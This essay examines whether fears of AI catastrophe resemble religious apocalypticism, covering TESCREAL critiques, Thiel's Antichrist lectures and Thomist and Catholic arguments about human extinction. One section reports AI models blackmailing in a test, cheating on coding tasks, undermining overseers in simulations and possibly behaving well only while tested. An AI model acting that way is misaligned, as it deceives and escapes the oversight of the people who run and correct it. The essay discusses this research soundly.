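Many who took up the cause came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Some of its members became longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority today. Their case rests partly on how many people could live in the future. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) cites a low estimate of 10^16 future people if humanity stays on Earth. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save, on average, 10^10 lives, which is more than the number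 of people now alive. Bostrom's estimate for a future of simulated minds spread across space is 10^58.

The calculation gives possible people the same weight as actual ones, which many philosophers reject. Someone who rejects this weighting can still want to prevent extinction for the sake of people already born, but would be less willing to sacrifice other good causes to do so.

Effective altruists also funded work on potential risks from AI, with the foundation Open Philanthropy giving about $196 million in grants by December 2021. Some people who feared the technology also helped to build it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has credited Yudkowsky with a critical part in the decision to start the company. Many of the researchers who left OpenAI to found its rival Anthropic had ties to effective altruism.

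### How far the likeness to religion goes

Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, set out the comparison in an article called *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) and a book of the same name (2010). He took his evidence mainly from the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had written popular books about the coming age of intelligent machines. He compared their books with ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation.

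The ancient writers felt like strangers in a world spoiled by evil. They expected God to replace it soon with a perfect one, where the faithful would live for ever in glorified bodies. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, finds the same pattern in Moravec and Kurzweil. They see the body as the problem because it learns slowly and then dies. They expect to escape it by "uploading" their minds into computers, and they hope to resurrect the dead as accurate simulations. Technological evolution replaces God as the guarantee that this will happen.

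The two men's own writings document this likeness well. Kurzweil called his work a "spiritual quest" and spoke of the need for a new religion. Geraci attributes these beliefs to the Jewish and Christian background of Western culture. He contrasts this with Japan, where Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed their first robots and people have welcomed robots into ordinary life. His explanation is less secure than the likeness itself, because Japan and the United States differ in many ways besides religion. In a later symposium, which Geraci and Robinson (2019) introduced in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Syed Mustafa Ali objected that Geraci had also overlooked the history of race and colonialism.

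Moravec and Kurzweil were hopeful, so a comparison built on their books doesn't automatically fit people who warn of disaster. In an extract that ThePrint published from a later book, Geraci himself says that Hollywood's "apocalyptic" films are only "eschatological", because they show an end without the better world that apocalyptic believers expect to follow. Moynihan, a historian of ideas about extinction, similarly points out in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* that good finally triumphs in a religious apocalypse, whereas after extinction nobody would be left to care about good and evil.

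Still, many people who fear AI also hope for a great deal from it, so their views do pair salvation with doom. Brennan describes AI safety advocates as believing that AI could either kill everyone or let people live forever without material scarcity.

In 2023, the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argued that an overlapping set of movements, including transhumanism (the effort to overcome human limits through technology), effective altruism and longtermism, drives the race to build AGI. They named the set TESCREAL, after the movements' initials, and Torres calls it a secular religion. Torres grew up evangelical and has said that transhumanism later filled "a religion-shaped hole". This is direct evidence of what these ideas did for one believer, but little evidence about others.

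Some of Torres's parallels are loose. Torres compares the singularity to the Rapture, but in the Rapture God lifts the faithful out of the world, while the singularity, if it came, would affect everyone whatever they believed. Torres also likens freezing a body after death to resurrection. Both involve a hope of living again, but freezing relies on future medicine rather than on God.

The idea of a small group with special knowledge partly fits. Cremer and Kemp found the study of existential risk clustered in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and a New York Times profile, *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, calls Yudkowsky "Silicon Valley's version of a doomsday preacher". But few people understand any specialised subject. Members of a sect typically rely on a revelation that outsiders cannot check, whereas Yudkowsky and Bostrom published their reasoning for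 anyone to criticise. The group has also grown far beyond them, as the international panel behind Bengio's report shows.

Critics object that Torres and Gebru group together people who disagree about the main question. Brennan thinks it is dishonest to put the investor Marc Andreessen with people who think AI could end the world. In Brennan's account, Andreessen expects AI to change the world roughly as the internet did. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the label is "highly polemical" and leaves out other strands in the history of AI.

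The charge of religion has become a way to attack people who warn of AI catastrophe. In April 2026 a man threw a petrol bomb at Altman's gate in San Francisco. Police charged a 20-year-old who had cited Yudkowsky as an influence and whose parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. Yudkowsky condemned the attack. Andreessen responded by blaming "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult".

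Torres, however, thinks the danger is real, and expects that any attempt to build the future these movements want would end in human extinction. Someone can therefore call the movement a religion and still agree with Yudkowsky that the companies should stop.

### What a religious shape proves

Calling a forecast false because it resembles a religious belief is an example of the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its origin instead of the evidence for it. Around 1930 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian priest and physicist, proposed that the universe had expanded from a single dense beginning. Some physicists distrusted the idea partly because it sounded like Genesis. In 1965 radio astronomers reported faint radiation of the kind such a beginning should have left behind, and Lemaître's priesthood had no bearing on that evidence.

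Philosophers had the same dispute over the idea of progress. Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that the modern belief in progress was only a secular version of the Christian hope for the end of history, and therefore illegitimate. Hans Blumenberg replied in the 1960s that people had developed the idea themselves from accumulating discoveries, after the promised end failed to arrive. He argued that Christianity left behind large questions about where history is going, and that people then stretched the sensible idea of progress to answer them. Moynihan applies this to AI, holding that the risks are "very real" but that inherited expectations can distort how people picture them, for example by making them imagine superintelligence as all-powerful.

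The origins of a belief do matter when a listener has only the believer's word for it. If someone would predict the end of the world whatever the facts, others learn little from the prediction. That is a reason to discount the prediction, but not to discount an experiment that anyone can repeat.

The record of failed predictions is a better objection than the resemblance to religion. The Panacea Society was formed by a small group in Bedford, England, in 1919. According to Geraci and Robinson, its last member was still waiting for Jesus to return when she died in 2012. Secular forecasters have done badly too. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* compares Yudkowsky with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted disaster from overpopulation and later said that only his dates were wrong. Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not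 be built before 2000. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Center for Genetics and Society's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* adds that he expected his own institute to build a superintelligence by about 2010.

This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a date and to start from a low probability. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because nobody would be alive to record a correct forecast. Some forecasts also fail because people act on them. Shariatmadari lists the Y2K bug among the false alarms, but programmers spent years repairing software before 2000.

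As Shariatmadari puts it, a person can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right", and strong evidence can raise even a low initial estimate of the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that the record of such forecasts led someone to give this one a chance of one in a thousand. Evidence 50 times more likely to appear if the danger were real than if it were not would raise that chance to nearly one in twenty.

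### Can anyone test the forecast?

Defenders of the warnings reply that the warnings describe mechanisms that researchers can look for, whereas a preacher who calculates a date from the Book of Daniel offers nothing to examine in a laboratory.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, deny that this is true of Yudkowsky and Soares. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, so they have a commercial interest in the answer, but their argument deserves to be judged on its merits. They call the book's method "more theology than science" because Yudkowsky and Soares reason at length about ideal, all-powerful beings, explain their ideas through parables, and allow only two outcomes, success or extinction. Their main complaint is that no observation seems to count against the book's case. Yudkowsky and Soares see a sign of alien motives when an AI misbehaves, and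 when it behaves well they answer that its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings biscuits to the office is plotting to poison everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares do cite evidence, including a model that resorted to blackmail in a test and another that regularly cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and cheating are human failings, so they do not support a theory of alien minds. They are right about the word "alien", but this does little to show that the systems are safe. A commenter on their essay pointed out that a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too.

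The dispute is easier to judge one claim at a time. Researchers can test whether training produces goals that developers did not intend, and the coin experiment showed that it can. They can also test whether a system will undermine its overseers to reach a goal. Models told to succeed at all costs did this in simulations that Bengio and colleagues cite. If such behaviour became rarer as systems grew more capable, including in situations unlike their training, the warning would be much weaker.

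The claim that engineers will get only one try is much harder to test in advance. Barnett and colleagues think it is mistaken. They expect AI to pass through many stages at which it can resist control in some situations but not in others, so developers can fix faults as they appear, as they did with cars and planes. This is a good reply if the faults are visible, but if a system behaves well only while people are testing it, developers may not learn what needs fixing. The comparison with theology therefore has some force against near-certainty about extinction, but little against the more modest claim that developers can't yet reliably control what their systems learn to pursue.

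### Whose values define a catastrophe

Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked at the Oxford and Cambridge centres where much of the field had developed. They objected that its leading scholars had built a particular morality, which they called the "techno-utopian approach", into the study of extinction. They did not object to studying extinction itself. The approach combines transhumanism and longtermism with total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise total well-being, including by bringing more happy people into existence.

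The combination affects what counts as a disaster. Bostrom's typology treats a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest physically possible control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that this puts a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technical progress in the same category as one destroyed by nuclear war. Some people, such as a monk or a farmer, might consider the billion-year future a success.

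Cremer and Kemp offer some evidence that few people share these values. In one survey, less than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent were men. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that neither survey measures what the world's population thinks, and they call for more research. They say that an unpopular view may be correct, but they worry that a small group supported by billionaires could steer decisions that affect everyone.

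*Democratising Risk*, in the revised version by Cremer and Kemp (2024), recommends the same remedies. It says scholars should study how a catastrophe might happen separately from what would make the future good, bring a wider range of people into the field, and let the public deliberate about policy. This argument gives a reason to include religious voices, since a field that hopes to reflect humanity's values cannot leave out the traditions from which most people learn theirs. The Future of Life Institute, which Elon Musk's $10 million donation helped to launch, cites similar numbers in its own outreach to religions.

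Inviting bishops and imams does not by itself make the field democratic, because they are also an elite and may not share the views of their congregations. They cannot settle how likely a catastrophe is, but they can help decide which futures would count as one and what people may rightly do to prevent it.

### Thiel and the Antichrist

Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and of the surveillance company Palantir, thinks trying to prevent catastrophe could itself be catastrophic. He made this argument in four lectures in San Francisco in 2025. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) reports on them from recordings. He has since repeated the argument in Rome and Nashville and in the religious journal First Things.

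In Christian tradition the Antichrist is a deceiver who appears before the end of history. In a Hoover Institution interview, Thiel describes him as someone who seeks to rule a single world state, and counts Nero and perhaps Napoleon as early examples. He argues that a modern Antichrist would come to power by talking constantly about Armageddon. Frightened people would accept "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, without asking what they were giving up, and would get a world government that held back technology to prevent disaster. According to *EA as Antichrist*, Thiel sees AI as the only promising way out of stagnation, and so believes that those who would halt it serve the Antichrist's purpose. He has said that the Antichrist would probably present himself as a great humanitarian, even as an effective altruist. Tuddenham reports in *Peter Thiel says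 Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (2026) that by October 2026 Thiel was accusing the pope of seizing on AI's unpopularity.

Christian critics answer partly from the Bible. A writer in Arc Magazine notes that in biblical and medieval sources the Antichrist takes part in Armageddon, whereas Thiel's gains power by warning of it. The writer also denies that the passage in Thessalonians means what Thiel says it means. The passage, which doesn't mention an Antichrist, says that destruction will come suddenly on people who are saying "peace and safety". This is a warning about complacency, and it applies more naturally to those who dismiss a danger than to those who fear one.

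Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel in Rome* objects to Thiel's use of the *katechon*, the Greek word in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians for whatever holds back the Antichrist. The critic says Thiel's lectures reinterpret the idea in terms of regulation and caution, so that people who slow technology prepare the way for the Antichrist, while those who speed it up resist him. The critic concludes that Thiel has fitted theology to a plan he already had. The Nerd Reich, a newsletter hostile to Thiel, says in *Peter Thiel Antichrist Fiasco Sparks International Concern* that his thesis also failed to persuade an audience of Catholic theologians at the University of Innsbruck.

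Another reason for caution is that the label "Antichrist" can be applied to almost any powerful enemy. During the Napoleonic Wars, according to Seen & Unseen, Britain's rulers cast Napoleon as the Antichrist and their own country as the new Israel. Smiley (2026), in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, applies the label to Thiel himself, citing his wealth, his influence and the technology he supplies for watching citizens.

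Thiel is right, even without the Antichrist, that governments have used fear to take powers they would not otherwise have got. Cremer and Kemp, who share none of his theology, also warn that exceptional measures against catastrophe could do great harm. Anyone who proposes a global ban should therefore explain who would enforce it, who could overrule the enforcers, and how it would end. But limits on a technology do not require a world state. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear weapons while remaining rivals. Thiel also gives too little weight to the possibility that unrestricted AI would itself concentrate power in one company, one government, or a system that nobody could control.

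A commentary in Fortune (2026) observes that Thiel's description of the Antichrist exactly matches the people who want to regulate him. His business interests are a good reason to check his reasoning carefully, but they don't refute it, just as a resemblance to the Book of Revelation doesn't refute Yudkowsky's argument.

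## Christian arguments about whether humanity could destroy itself, 2021–2024

Thiel worries about what frightened people will accept to survive. Other Christian writers have asked whether God would let humanity destroy itself, and what kind of wrong it would be to cause that destruction. The atomic bomb had already raised both questions. From 2021, a philosopher and a Catholic priest, each writing partly for effective altruists, revisited them for a longer list of dangers, including AI.

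### Riedener's case from Aquinas

In *Human Extinction from a Thomist Perspective* (2021), published in a book on effective altruism and religion, Riedener looked for reasons to prevent extinction that a Christian could accept without the longtermists' calculation of future lives. He suspected that Christian love is "more about making people happy than about making happy people", so he drew on Aquinas instead.

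Riedener begins with natural law. Aquinas held that God governs the universe by reason, and that people can partly work out God's plan from the inclinations he gave them. They share with all things an inclination to stay in existence, and with animals an inclination to mate and raise young. They alone among animals have an inclination to know the truth about God. Having children is therefore part of their purpose. Aquinas approved of celibacy, so he held that people have a duty to have children as a group, not that each person must. Riedener argues that if humanity wiped itself out, it would be "a total moral failure". The whole species would fail in this duty, with no second chance, and would lose every other human good on earth, since all of them depend on somebody being alive.

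The word "moral" is too strong at this stage of the argument. People killed by an engineered virus or a runaway AI would have kept having children until then, so they would not have neglected the duty to have them. Natural law can explain why their extinction would defeat a God-given purpose, but it does not yet show that anyone sinned.

Riedener's second premise, about humility, is meant to show what humanity would have done wrong if it caused its own extinction. Aquinas followed Augustine in treating pride as the gravest sin. A proud person in this sense seeks powers that belong to God, such as deciding who lives and who dies. Riedener argues that if people died out because of a technology they could not control, they must have overestimated their mastery of it. On this view, they would have made a life-and-death decision on an astronomical scale, which would be an enormous form of pride.

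But a charge of pride needs evidence about motives, which an outcome alone cannot provide. Engineers might know that they lack control and carry on because they expect a rival to finish first, which is closer to fear than to pride. Christians for Impact's *AI Risk* (2025), a guide for Christians considering work on the problem, lists some motives that would fit the charge, including the wish to be the person who brings in utopia and the wish to have superhuman AI in time to become immortal. It compares such projects to the Tower of Babel. Developers with those motives match Aquinas's description well, but others may not.

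Riedener's last premise concerns the value of humanity. Aquinas thought human beings the most valuable of all bodily creatures because only they can know God, and he identified the image of God with this intellectual capacity. To contrast this view with utilitarianism, Riedener imagines a world containing only one lizard enjoying the sun. A standard utilitarian would consider this world worse than one of flourishing societies only by degree, since both contain some pleasure, whereas for Aquinas it lacks an entire kind of goodness. This is the most secure of Riedener's premises, because most Christians already hold some version of it and it requires no guess about anyone's motives.

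Riedener points out that a Christian can accept some of these considerations and reject others, and that none of them requires Aquinas's own views on contraception, the death penalty or animals. He also admits that a few Christians would have disagreed with even the mildest version of the first consideration, such as the medieval Cathars, who thought that having children was evil.

### From a terrible outcome to a duty

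Hardly anyone intends human extinction, so a defender of risky technology might appeal to the doctrine of double effect, which Riedener credits to Aquinas. The doctrine sometimes permits an act with both good and bad effects, provided that the person intends only the good ones. For example, someone who fights off an attacker might foresee the attacker's death without intending it.

Riedener replies that the doctrine applies only if the good is in proportion to the harm and the harmful act is necessary for achieving it. He accepts that technologies such as AI promise important goods. But he thinks safety research and international agreements would reduce the danger while sacrificing little of the benefit, so people who do without them do not meet these conditions. He compares them to a driver who speeds through a pedestrian crossing to be on time for a faculty meeting. Aquinas wrote that a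 person who kills by accident, without having taken "due care", is in a sense guilty of homicide.

Riedener draws on Aquinas but has to correct him to apply this to AI. Aquinas wrote that an act is no worse for consequences that follow it only "by accident and seldom". Riedener answers that throwing stones off a cliff is wrong even if they kill somebody below in only 5 per cent of cases. He would weigh a harm by its probability as well as its size. This is surely an improvement, but it brings back some of the calculation he had hoped to avoid. Somebody must estimate how dangerous a particular AI project is, and what would be lost by delaying it, before a Christian can know whether it fails the test.

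Riedener treats avoiding extinction as part of the duty not to kill rather than as charity, a stricter conclusion than most effective altruists would expect from a Christian. Charity leaves people some choice about whom to help, and Aquinas thought they should put those closest to them first. The duty not to kill does not allow this choice or weaken with time, since an act that will kill someone in a thousand years is as wrong as one that will kill someone next month. On this view, Christians cannot make up for neglecting this duty by giving more to the poor.

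Whether that follows depends on who is acting. A company that trains a dangerous system has a duty not to cause a catastrophe. But a retired teacher deciding whether to give £50 to AI safety research or to a famine appeal has built nothing dangerous. By supporting the research, she would be protecting people from harm that others might do. That looks like ordinary charity, which she may weigh against the famine. The strict duty applies to her only if humanity as a whole is acting and she shares responsibility for what it does. Riedener assumes this, but concedes that it may be controversial.

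The same strictness limits what anyone may do to prevent extinction. A utilitarian might have to approve of killing an innocent scientist if that reduced the risk enough, but in Riedener's view, a Christian may not kill, lie or steal to reduce it.

### If AI took humanity's place

Riedener limits his case to human-caused extinction that happens before any non-human intelligence has superseded humanity. He mentions AI as one possible cause, but this limit excludes the best-known AI scenario, told by Yudkowsky and Soares, in which the machine that kills everyone continues to exist.

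He leaves open the other case, in which people turn themselves into a non-human AI. He asks whether they would miss their natural end or fulfil it through their ingenuity, whether doing so would be pride or a proper use of human abilities, and whether the universe would lose its most valuable inhabitants or gain better ones.

Some people welcome the prospect of AI replacing humanity. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opposing opinions about AI risk, records the hope that machines could carry "Earth-origin life and human legacy" into the future. In one version, AI-led missions take human knowledge and DNA into space as a time capsule. Christians for Impact finds it deeply worrying that some leading AI scientists and developers have called AI humanity's rightful heir or said that people should not resist being displaced.

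Riedener's premises lead to different conclusions here. The natural law conclusion hardly changes, because a time capsule cannot have children and the human species would still have ended, unless machines count as offspring. The humility argument depends on how the change came about. An AI that killed people against their will would be a technology that its makers wrongly thought they could control. A voluntary transformation would involve no killing, so a critic would have to show that redesigning human nature is itself a claim to God's powers.

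The value of humanity is the hardest to apply. If the image of God consists in intellect, as Aquinas thought, and if an AI could truly understand things and know God, then the universe would still contain something in God's image after people were gone. Many Christians today would object that God gives people their dignity whatever their abilities. If a newborn does not need intelligence to have that dignity, intelligence alone would not give it to a machine. A Christian who doubts that machines understand anything can reach the same conclusion more directly, since a universe of unthinking machines would be as empty as the lizard's universe. On Aquinas's view, then, how much would be lost if AI replaced people depends greatly on whether AI has a mind.

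### A power that the doctrine did not foresee

Piotr Wygnanski posted *A Theologian's Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2022, under the name Peter Wyg. He was a Catholic priest who had trained in electronic engineering and was working on a doctorate in theology at Durham University. "Anthropogenic" means caused by people. The essay is about humanity's power to annihilate itself, which he calls the *potestas annihilationis*.

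Wygnanski argues that humanity's power to destroy itself raises a new question for doctrine. When the Church worked out its teaching about the end of history, nobody could imagine human beings causing it themselves, so believers assumed that humanity would last until God's appointed moment. He wants theologians to examine that assumption. He justifies this by citing John Henry Newman, a nineteenth-century English cardinal, who held that doctrine can develop in response to new knowledge as long as its principles stay the same.

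Wygnanski's biblical case starts with God's command to be fruitful and God's promise that Abraham's descendants would be as numerous as the stars. Wygnanski notes that astronomers now know of at least two trillion galaxies, and wonders whether the promise might be literally true. Jesus also set no time limit when he told his followers to make disciples of all nations. When he did not return as soon as the first Christians had expected, the writer of 2 Peter explained the delay as God's patience, which gave more people a chance to repent.

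Wygnanski then argues that the date of Christ's return is not fixed. He relies on a 2017 book by Christopher Hays and colleagues, who hold that it depends partly on what people do. Some early Christian writers thought so too, including Justin Martyr, who wrote that God was putting off the destruction of the world for the sake of Christians. If people can affect how history goes, Wygnanski reasons, they may also be able to ruin it, and humanity could waste its vocation as a young person can. He rejects the idea that God would bring history to an end as a "safety net in case of man-made calamity".

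It is doubtful that an open date for Christ's return makes human extinction possible. If God can delay the return in response to human repentance, he can presumably also bring it forward in response to human folly, which would make it easier for him to act before the last person dies. The promise to Abraham raises a similar problem, because anyone who takes it as a literal guarantee of countless descendants has a reason to think that humanity will survive long enough to produce them. One sympathetic commenter, a traditionalist Anglo-Catholic, extended this reading to 300 billion trillion descendants and an "inter-Galactic Empire", but admitted that it was speculative.

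### The objection from Christ's return

The most serious challenge to Wygnanski came in the comments below his essay, from a scholar who had grown up Catholic and left the faith. Christian creeds state that Christ will come to judge "the living and the dead". Paul told the Thessalonians that those "who are alive, who are left" on that day will be caught up together with the dead to meet Christ. Jesus promised that the gates of Hades would not prevail against his church. It follows that some people, including some Christians, will be alive when Christ returns, so humanity cannot become extinct before then.

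The commenter added that Christ's return ranks with the atonement and the resurrection among the beliefs that make someone a Christian, so theologians could not revise it as a minor detail. The commenter concluded that awareness of human extinction is "purely secular" and that Christianity cannot absorb it and remain Christian.

Historians of ideas would accept part of this. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues note in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026) that many religious traditions describe terrible but temporary upheavals, and that thinkers began to consider the permanent end of the species only in the Enlightenment. But dismissing the idea of human extinction because of its origin would be another case of the genetic fallacy.

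Wygnanski answered that Christians have always believed an individual can fail to live up to God's hope for his salvation, despite providence, God's care for and direction of history. He noted that people of deep faith still look both ways before crossing the road. He proposed extending this freedom to fail from the individual to the species.

The commenter replied that theologians who study damnation are trying to understand Scripture's teaching that some individuals will not be saved, whereas a theologian who allows for extinction has to explain how its teaching that people will be alive when Christ returns could be false. This is a good answer, because the freedom of individuals to fail shows that God tolerates failure in general but can't cancel a particular promise.

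Judas is a closer parallel, as the commenter acknowledged. Jesus said that one of his disciples would betray him, and theologians have long debated whether Judas was still free not to. The commenter did not think the cases were exactly alike and did not develop the comparison, but it may help reconcile the two sides. A common view is that Judas could have refused, and Jesus simply knew he would not. Similarly, humanity might have the power to destroy itself completely while God knows that it never will. This preserves human responsibility, which Wygnanski cares about most, and concedes the commenter's main point that total extinction will not happen before Christ's return.

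A third participant thought this concession was harmless, because people can be certain of an outcome and still have to work for it. The participant gave the comment itself as an example, having been sure of finishing it but still having to write it. The first commenter objected that providence is more than a plan carried out through human effort, since Christians believe God also acts directly in the world.

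### What the replies achieve

Some Christians deny that God has ruled out extinction. George Pitcher, writing in Premier Christianity after AI experts warned of human extinction in 2023, suggested that God may be capable of letting humanity destroy itself and starting again from nothing. Riedener argues that if all the misery in history is compatible with providence, extinction must at least be possible. He acknowledges that God's promise after Noah's flood might suggest that humanity will survive, but argues that many more biblical passages point towards extinction than towards a boundless future. In the Book of Revelation, for example, nations gather for war just before earth and heaven vanish.

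These arguments work against a vague confidence that God would never let such a thing happen, but not against the verses about the living. The passage in Revelation is weak support anyway, because in it fire from heaven destroys the armies and they do not kill off humanity themselves. A Christian might do better to question what "the living" means. In his *Enchiridion*, Augustine allowed that "the living" in the creed might mean the righteous and "the dead" the wicked. That reading removes one support for the objection, though Paul's words about those "who are left" are harder to read this way.

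A better reply is to accept the objection in full, since it rules out only the death of every human being before Christ returns. Paul's words could still be fulfilled if eight billion people died and ten thousand survived. Christians for Impact makes a similar argument, pointing out that God allowed the World Wars and the bubonic plague, and that a disaster short of extinction could still be extremely bad. Christ might return during an extinction event and stop it, but according to the guide, that would still be a kind of doomsday.

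This argument works even if the objector's premises are granted, and it needs no theory of free will. The Bible passage that believers cite for reassurance also supports it. Life, Hope & Truth's *Will Humans Go Extinct?*, from the Church of God, a Worldwide Association, quotes Jesus as saying that "unless those days were shortened, no flesh would be saved". It concludes that Christ will return when humanity is close to extinction and save it. But the verse describes the worst suffering in history before his return.

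Accepting this reply weakens the longtermist case, much of which rests on the people who could live over the next billion years. A believer who is sure that God controls the long-term future has less reason to base his priorities on them. *Christians and effective altruism* makes this point and suggests that Christians might instead worry about "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly hand over control, or about somebody fixing the wrong values in place for good. A believer would expect even those disasters to end when Christ returned, though they could last a very long time. The reply also weakens Riedener's case. If extinction cannot happen, neither can the irreversible failure or the loss of a whole kind of goodness, leaving only the duty to take due care not to kill people. That duty may be enough, since carelessness that kills billions is about as grave as any wrong could be.

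Another reply is that a promise about the outcome does not excuse negligence. Riedener compares extinction with road accidents. A Christian may believe that whatever happens on the roads accords with God's will, but still has to check the brakes. This argument works against anyone who relies on providence in general. It needs adjusting for those who rely on a specific promise, because God has not promised drivers that they will arrive safely. If he had promised this to one driver, she would still need brakes to protect pedestrians. Similarly, the promise of Christ's return means that the species will survive, but not that any particular person will.

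Matthew's Gospel also gives Christians a more direct answer. The devil invites Jesus to jump from the top of the temple, quoting a psalm that promises angels will catch him. Jesus does not dispute the psalm, but replies that people must not put God to the test. By this teaching, using a sound promise as an excuse for recklessness is wrong even if nobody gets hurt.

The remaining reply is that God may keep his promise through human precautions. Christians for Impact notes that in the Bible God often rescued the Israelites through human leaders. The Acts of the Apostles has a closer parallel, in which a certain promise depends on people acting. During a storm at sea, an angel tells Paul that everyone on board will survive. When the sailors try to escape in the ship's boat, Paul still warns the soldiers that they cannot be saved unless the sailors stay. The soldiers cut the boat loose, and everyone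 reaches land.

This means human effort need not be pointless, provided that God sometimes works through people, as nearly all Christians accept. It doesn't show that he will do so in this case. Life, Hope & Truth expects the rescue to come from Christ's return itself, and describes the real solution as "outside of our control". A believer who agrees has no reason to think that a treaty on AI will save the species, but still has reason to support one for the sake of those who might die before the rescue.

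### Stewardship, love and the will to make sacrifices

Christians who want to prevent such deaths can appeal to simpler principles than Aquinas's. Christians for Impact starts from stewardship, the idea that people hold creation in trust and must answer to God for how they use it. The ability to make technology is part of creation, so it is held in the same trust. This makes developers accountable, but it does not always favour caution. In Jesus's parable of the talents, the master condemns the servant who buried the money entrusted to him to keep it safe. By the same reasoning, a steward could be at fault for withholding a medicine as well as for releasing a dangerous machine.

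Love of neighbour gives clearer guidance because it focuses on the people who would be hurt. Christians for Impact applies it to "the least of these", the poor and powerless people Jesus identified with, and concludes that nobody should develop risky technology for profit without careful judgement. If a catastrophe is possible within decades, many of the people it would harm are already alive, so a Christian can act out of love for them without deciding how much unborn people count.

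The Gospel asks people to love all humanity as they would their closest family, and Effective Altruism for Christians sees no reason to exclude future generations. One difficulty is that Christ might return before those generations exist. *Christians should be longtermists* illustrates this worry with a video game that warned the player that only five turns were left, so the best strategy was to spend all the gold at once. The writer does not think Christians should live like that. The Gospels suggest a reason, since Jesus says that nobody knows the day or the hour, and a player with no warning would be foolish to spend everything.

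Coleman and colleagues found that the general public cares about future people but is less willing to put other priorities aside for them. The duty to protect future generations was among the reasons participants endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction bad. But when 251 Americans ranked eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In an experiment with 1,000 people, the researchers prompted half to consider how likely the death of a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. This group then set a lower threshold for extinction, with a median of 9.5 per cent rather than 20 per cent, but gave extinction no more priority over everyday issues than the others did.

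In *Motivation from Joseph Ratzinger's Eschatological Realism for Protecting Humanity's Future*, Wygnanski (2024) leaves aside whether extinction is possible and considers what could motivate people to prevent it. He finds the usual motives for sacrifice weak when the people who would benefit live far in the future. Self-interest fails because future people can do little for those alive now. Sympathy is hard to feel for people who may never exist. Loyalty to a group fades as the group grows, and philosophers do not agree on what principle would make the sacrifice obligatory.

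Wygnanski's remedy comes from Joseph Ratzinger, the German theologian who became Pope Benedict XVI. In his eschatology, or teaching about the last things, Ratzinger rejected the hope that people can perfect the world within history. He compared those who live for a future utopia to Tantalus, who in Greek myth could never reach the fruit above his head, because the better world always belongs to some later generation. Eternity, in Ratzinger's view, is not a later point in time, and someone who lives in communion with God already shares in it. Through Christ, that person is united with everyone else who belongs to God, including those not yet born. Wygnanski concludes that a Christian can feel bound to future people as members of one body, and so be more willing to make sacrifices for them.

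This fits awkwardly with Wygnanski's earlier essay, which tried to inspire readers with the saints, music and forms of prayer that a long future might bring. Ratzinger's warning about Tantalus applies to such hopes too. Wygnanski could answer that the music matters because he loves the people who would hear it. More importantly, although the public's reluctance supports his diagnosis, he offers no evidence that believers who hold Ratzinger's view do more for future generations than other people do.

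### Fatalism and the welcome for disaster

Belief in the end times could also make people less willing to prevent disasters. According to a 2010 Pew poll cited by Torres (2017), 41 per cent of Americans and 58 per cent of white evangelicals thought that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. If many of them saw no point in prevention, governments would find it harder to act.

Matthew Billet and colleagues surveyed 1,409 Americans for *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*. The sample included Catholics, two kinds of Protestant, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. About a third expected the world to end within their lifetime. The researchers separately measured how soon people expected the end, whether they thought humans or God would cause it, how much personal influence they felt they had, and whether they thought the end would be good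 or bad. According to UC Irvine's summary, *Apocalypse now?*, people who thought the end was near and humans were causing it saw greater risks and supported more extreme action against them, while those who thought divine forces controlled the end were less likely to support prevention.

Expecting the end soon therefore does not alone make people passive. Their response seems to depend on whether they think humans have any say in it, although a survey like this cannot establish which belief causes which. Billet also reported that both religious and non-religious people gave humans an important role in the fate of the species, so many believers evidently combine that view with faith in providence. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* reports mixed evidence on climate change and describes research on young American evangelicals who saw the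 apocalypse more as a chance of renewal than as destruction.

That hope can lead Christians to welcome disaster. When Jesus describes the terrors before his return, he tells his followers to lift up their heads, "because your redemption is drawing near". Christians for Impact quotes the verse to keep people who work on AI risk from despair. Life, Hope & Truth also quotes it, then asks Christians to pray for Christ's return so that God will cut the time short. Neither group suggests hastening the terrors, and a Christian who hastened them would be causing the deaths of neighbours he is supposed to love. Longing for Christ's return has not always made Christians impatient for the end. Tertullian, writing around the year 200, reported that Christians prayed for the emperors, for peace and for the end to be delayed.

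## How much weight expert warnings deserve from people who do not share the experts' beliefs

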